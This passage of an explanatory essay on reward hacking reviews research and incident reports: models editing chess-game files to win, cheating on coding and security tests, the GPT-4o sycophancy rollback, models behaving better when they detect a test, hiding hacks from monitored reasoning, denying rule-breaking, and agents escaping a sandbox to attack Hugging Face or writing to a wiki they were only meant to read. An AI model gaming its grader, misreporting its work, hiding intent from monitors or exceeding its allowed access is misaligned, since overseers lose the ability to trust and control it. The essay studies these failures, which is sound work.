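To confirm this explanation, they compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random. The lottery gave the same average reward as the checker at the start, but its reward did not rise as the model improved. At a ratio of 0.95 on one logic task, all four runs with the checker recovered from an early fall, and all four with the lottery collapsed.

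Giving a much larger reward for finding bugs created the opposite problem. At a ratio of 3, the two code models judged only 45% and 52% of correct programs to be correct. Even a checker that never accepts a false bug report can't prevent this failure, because it is caused by the relative sizes of the two rewards. Shaped rewards in games can fail in the same way when they are too large.

### Why some imperfect checkers still work

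Other studies have found that models learn well from unreliable checkers, and *Wrong the Same Way* describes three from 2026. Plesner and colleagues found that models trained with a checker that made errors in up to 20% of its decisions performed within one point of models trained without errors. Rad and colleagues found that checker errors slow learning but do not change its final result, as long as the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Zhang compared weak and strong sets of code tests and found that most of the wrong programs a model wrote after training were ones it already wrote before training.

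Random errors do little harm because a model can't learn to cause them. If a checker reverses 20% of its decisions at random, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so training still favors correct answers. Another checker might reverse far fewer decisions but always accept one recognizable kind of wrong answer, and the model can then earn full reward by always giving that kind of answer.

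A checker's error rate can therefore change during training even when the checker stays the same. In the starting mixture of the last-two-digits experiment, the checker accepted about 43% of wrong answers. By the end of training it accepted about 99% of them, because the model had learned to write wrong answers that passed. Measuring the checker's accuracy before training would have greatly understated its final error rate.

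*Wrong the Same Way* trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplications, such as 7 × 8. The checker always accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem, but the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Hacks spread when the checker accepted the same mistake on many problems.

Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. This share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer passed on only one problem, and the network became 97.4% accurate. When the same wrong answer passed on every problem, the share ended at 16% on average and accuracy at 84%. The share ranged from 2% to 56% over ten runs, and half the runs ended below the initial 12.8%. With a learning rate three times as high, all ten runs ended well above 12.8%.

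Because a network uses the same weights for every problem, training can suppress a hack as well as spread it. If the answer "17" passes on one problem, updates from that problem make the network more likely to write "17", but updates from problems where it fails make the network less likely to write it. If "17" passes on every problem, no updates discourage it. This may explain why studies disagree. Exploitation of gaps in the tests for individual programming problems may fade during training, while a trick that works on any problem, such as changing the tests themselves, may spread. The researchers call this a hypothesis because they tested only a very small network on an artificial task.

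Whether a checker's errors are shared across problems also affects which faults developers should fix first. Researchers compared two repairs to a checker that removed the same number of errors. The first stopped it from accepting a wrong answer that had passed on every problem, and the second stopped it from accepting wrong answers that had each passed on a single problem. Accuracy was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points.

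A strong KL penalty did not work as a substitute for repairs. When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, ordinary training removed most of the hacks by itself. A strong penalty kept the network near its starting mixture of right and wrong answers and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

### Winning at chess by changing the game's files

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research told language models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than any of the models. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game, and some altered the game's files instead of trying to outplay Stockfish. Morris (2025) reported in *Sore loser* that others got help from Stockfish itself.

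Bondarenko and colleagues found that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often did this without being prompted to. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lacked the same kind of reasoning training, did it only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025) quotes o1-preview's reasoning in a losing position, in which the model wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

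AlphaZero also trained to win at chess, and nobody reported anything similar. It could affect the board only by choosing a legal move. Separate code made the move and decided when the game was over, so every winning position had to come from legal play. In the Palisade test, the model could write to the files that determined the result. A winning position could come from good chess or from an edit, and a program that checked only the position could not distinguish the two.

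The win condition was the same in both cases, so the limits on AlphaZero's actions are what made its reward safe. Coding agents often work under conditions closer to those of the Palisade test, because they may be able to change the tests or the software that runs them. Developers can reduce this risk by running untouched copies of the tests on a separate machine, much as the NetHack competition's organizers ran the game separately from the entries.

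One objection is that editing a file isn't always cheating, since people who work on games often do it and the instructions asked for a win. This objection weakens the evidence that the models knowingly broke a rule, although the rules of chess are well known. It matters less for the comparison with AlphaZero, because rewarding such a win would reinforce file editing however the model understood the task.

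The test involved no training, so the models earned no reward for winning. An experiment that kept the win signal but made the environment more complicated could explain why board games have so few exploits. This test comes close to that, but it also replaced a chess program with a language model, so the environment was not the only difference.

The flaws in these experiments have close counterparts in games, and each calls for a different repair.

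| Flaw | Language models | Games | Most direct repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program accepts wrong work | Checker reads only the last two digits | NetHack code accepts a false Oracle | Correct the check |
| The program measures only part of the goal | Answer meets the constraint but ignores the request | CoastRunners boat circles for points | Change the reward |
| The agent can change what decides the result | Models edit the chess game's files | StarCraft agents hand their soldiers to the built-in player | Restrict what the agent can do |
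| A learned network overrates some behavior | DeepSeek's helpfulness reward rises as programming gets worse | Agents exploit frozen reward models in Atari | Collect new comparisons |

Verifiable rewards remove only the last of these flaws.

### Whether hacking carries over to other tasks

A habit that a language model learns on coding problems could appear in its other tasks, whereas an agent that exploits a bug in Q*bert can't use that bug anywhere else.

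*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* tested this with eight tasks that models could complete in unintended ways. In one, a programming problem came with a test that expected the wrong output. In another, a model had to summarize several articles, but one was missing. The model could pass a simple check by inventing a summary of the missing article. Five of the tasks involved no coding. For example, a sales assistant could reach its quota by recording an invalid sale.

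The researchers compared four pairs of public models, each with one model from before reinforcement learning for reasoning and one from after. The rate of exploitation rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The smallest rise was in a pair whose earlier model had learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models. On average, exploitation roughly quadrupled on coding tasks and rose by 43% on other tasks.

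The larger increase on coding tasks is consistent with models learning hacks from faulty tests during training, since coding was a large part of that training. But some earlier models could not hack the harder tasks because they were not capable enough to complete them. Some of the later models had also trained with reward models, so not all of the increase can be attributed to verifiable rewards. The researchers could not inspect the training data of the leading commercial models, and they say they can't distinguish learned exploits from a general style of reasoning.

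When the researchers told models not to use a particular exploit, the models almost stopped using it in the sales task but used it only somewhat less often in the programming tasks. Developers writing such instructions usually would not know which exploits to mention.

Anthropic studied the link to training more directly in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues published in November 2025. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, through extra training documents or instructions, and then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used for its production models. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing code checks. It pretended to share its developers' goals in 50% of responses in one test and sabotaged safety research in 12% of cases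 in another.

When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable in that setting, the model cheated just as much but did not become more broadly misaligned. The researchers told the model about the exploits in advance, so the study shows what can follow from reward hacking but not how often a model would discover the exploits by itself.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a different outcome for a model trained only by reinforcement learning. The model learned to hack in some situations and sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become broadly misaligned. The documents about cheating might explain why Anthropic's model became broadly misaligned, though the two studies also used different models and environments.

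## Reports from language models in production

Outsiders can see that a released chatbot flatters its users or cheats at a task, but they usually can't tell which reward caused the behavior. OpenAI published an unusually full account of one such case, a ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025.

### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Friday, April 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which researchers call sycophancy. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

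OpenAI trains these updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

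This can happen without any signal becoming less accurate. Suppose a frank answer earns 1.0 from the primary signal and 0.2 from the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer earns 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up a fifth of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.84 to 0.58. If it makes up half, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account does not give the real weights.)

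The fault was probably in what people approve of, rather than in a reward model's errors on unusual text. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so even a perfect record of their clicks would have rewarded some flattery. Labelers made the same kind of mistake when they approved of the simulated claw that only seemed to grasp things. OpenAI does not mention a KL anchor, and one might not have helped much, because flattery is ordinary human writing that the reference policy can already produce.

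Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges these user trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same feedback that the update had added to training. A model that had learned in training to win users' approval would therefore do well in these trials too.

Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI informally calls their sessions "vibe checks", the phrase Karpathy used to disparage RLHF, but here the vibe check was the test that picked up a problem. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the model based on positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let such concerns block a launch even when the metrics are good.

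In this account, the thumbs signal is a likely but unproven cause. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without it, which would have been the direct test. It is also unclear how new the signal was. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who understood this to be the company's first use of thumbs data as an additional reward and considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. But OpenAI's first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of how the company teaches its models, and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

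### Cheating by reasoning models in 2025

Most reports of cheating on automatically scored tasks come from people who tested finished models. In Palisade Research's chess test, OpenAI's o3 hacked the environment in 88% of its runs and never won a normal game. The older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) takes these figures from the August 2025 version of Palisade's paper. They replaced earlier figures that had circulated in the press.

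In *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, other researchers adapted the chess test and a test from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks by the evaluation nonprofit METR. They compared o3, o1-preview and three Claude models on these tests and on two scenarios about shutting a model down. Across the scenarios, o3 cheated by far the most, often even when told not to, and o1-preview came second. The researchers found this consistent with METR's and Palisade's results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 cheated less than Claude 3.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also served as the judge, so its own good result is less certain than the others.

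Developers had started to publish their own tests. Anthropic included reward hacking in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the safety report released with the models. It later corrected the card's figures for a test with impossible coding tasks. The correct figures had already appeared in August 2025, in an addendum for the next model, so anyone who drew a trend from the original card would have used an incorrect baseline.

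### Rates for current models

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models had to break into simulated computer systems and find a hidden string of characters. The institute counted a model as cheating when it went outside the task or broke the rules, for example by looking up a solution online, attacking a system that was not the target, or probing the test software for the answer.

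Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated. 茄子 (2026) gives the rates in a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告*. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.5 in 11.4% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The three OpenAI models took the same test, so their rates can be compared, but they show no trend. With this many runs, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

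On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with a different test. The test runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results.

| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
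| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 took the same test, so the drop from 14.1% to 4.1% is reasonable evidence of improvement, although the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Comparing Astra's 0.8% with the 12.6% that the UK institute measured for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't show that cheating has nearly vanished, because the two tests used different tasks and definitions. In one Gray Swan scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using, while the institute tested whether models broke rules to find an answer. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

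OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in the same simulation, which used more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. The flags cover more than reward hacking. The card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, the real reduction in misaligned behavior could be less than half.

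*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that OpenAI would have had little time to correct Sol's reward hacking, since the two models came out less than two months apart and plausibly had similar training. This is a fair reason to want more detail, but the claim about training is a guess. OpenAI credits the improvement to changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning, which is too broad a list to show how much of the improvement came from better rewards.

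In Google's report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (October 2026) wrote that Gemini 4 Argon had in rare cases tried to game its grading during training. They also wrote that it did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. Because the gaming happened during training, it is closer to reward hacking in the strict sense than any behavior found by testing a finished model. But "rare" in one company's training can't be compared with a percentage from another company's test.

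A low rate is also less reassuring if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a honeypot, a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

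Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30% on peralice's unfinished benchmark of such tasks, although the two tied in Gray Swan's test. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary coding task that wasn't designed as a trap. This work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that part of the recent decline may come from models getting better at recognizing tests.

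### Models that know what the designer wants

The CoastRunners boat had no concept of being in a race, but a language model can usually explain what a user wants. A language model's behavior can therefore show whether a system that understands the designer's intent still exploits the reward, which no game agent's behavior could show.

In tests, o3 often cheated even when instructed not to. Such an instruction removes most of the ambiguity about what the user wants, so the results suggest that a model can cheat while knowing that the user doesn't want it to. However, a model might still misjudge what counts as cheating, and a prompt that spells out the rules may reveal to the model that it is being tested.

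Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, worked with OpenAI on an experiment that avoids some of these problems. 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026) reports that the researchers made two copies of a late training checkpoint of o3 and trained each on invented documents until it held a particular belief about its developer. The first copy came to believe that the company's leaders valued honesty but that the grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The second came to believe that the leaders wanted the task finished but that the grader rewarded honesty.

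Each copy then promised a supervisor not to edit a certain file and received a task that required editing it. The first copy broke its promise in 87% of cases and the second in 9%. Both copies mostly did what they believed the grader would reward rather than what they believed the leaders wanted. The researchers used training to give the copies these beliefs because a model that read them in a prompt might have realized it was being tested.

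This result is strong evidence that this checkpoint's behavior depended on its beliefs about the grader. An ordinary test can't show that, because a model that tries to help and one that tries to score high act the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended. The result does not show how often the released o3 faced a conflict between the grader and the developer's intent. Invented documents may also change a model in ways the researchers did not plan.

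When the UK institute asked its five models whether they had broken the rules, most would not admit it, according to Constantin. Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal every case either. The institute cautioned that cheating does not imply a humanlike intention to deceive, and a false denial could come from a poor account of what happened rather than a wish to hide it. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 sometimes claimed that its solution used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. These claims at first convinced peralice that the grading software had raised a false alarm.

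Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well as its answers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report as finding that signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% during training, while words about hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

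If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. The model had learned to mention hacking less, which avoided the penalty, but had not learned to hack less. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Dragan and Popa cite this result as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

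### Which reports identify the reward

| Report | Behavior | What is known about the reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Flattered users | OpenAI suspects the thumbs signal combined with other changes |
| Google's small training run | Hacked without mentioning it | A penalty on reasoning, supported by a comparison run |
| Apollo's experiment on o3 | Broke promises when it expected a reward for doing so | Researchers set the model's beliefs, but its original training rewards are not public |
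| Tests by Palisade, the UK institute and Gray Swan | Cheated on tasks | Outsiders tested finished models and could not see the training |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | Tried to fool a benchmark's scorer | The scorer is known, but not which training rewards encouraged the behavior |

In the last case, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. The incident resembles the chess test on a much larger scale. A faulty reward during training could have produced this persistence, but so could training that rewarded persistence on honest tasks. The UK institute thinks that how much a model cheats depends heavily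 on how it was trained, not just on its abilities, but only the developers can check which training techniques matter.

Developers also decide what to disclose, and outsiders brought two of the largest known incidents to light. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, five days before OpenAI confirmed its part. In June, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's wrote about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki during a web-search task. They were supposed to only read the internet, but they found a way to write to the wiki and used it to share answers. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that independent researchers discovered the posts and that OpenAI acknowledged them afterward. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. OpenAI has since said that it is working on a framework for when and how to share such incidents.
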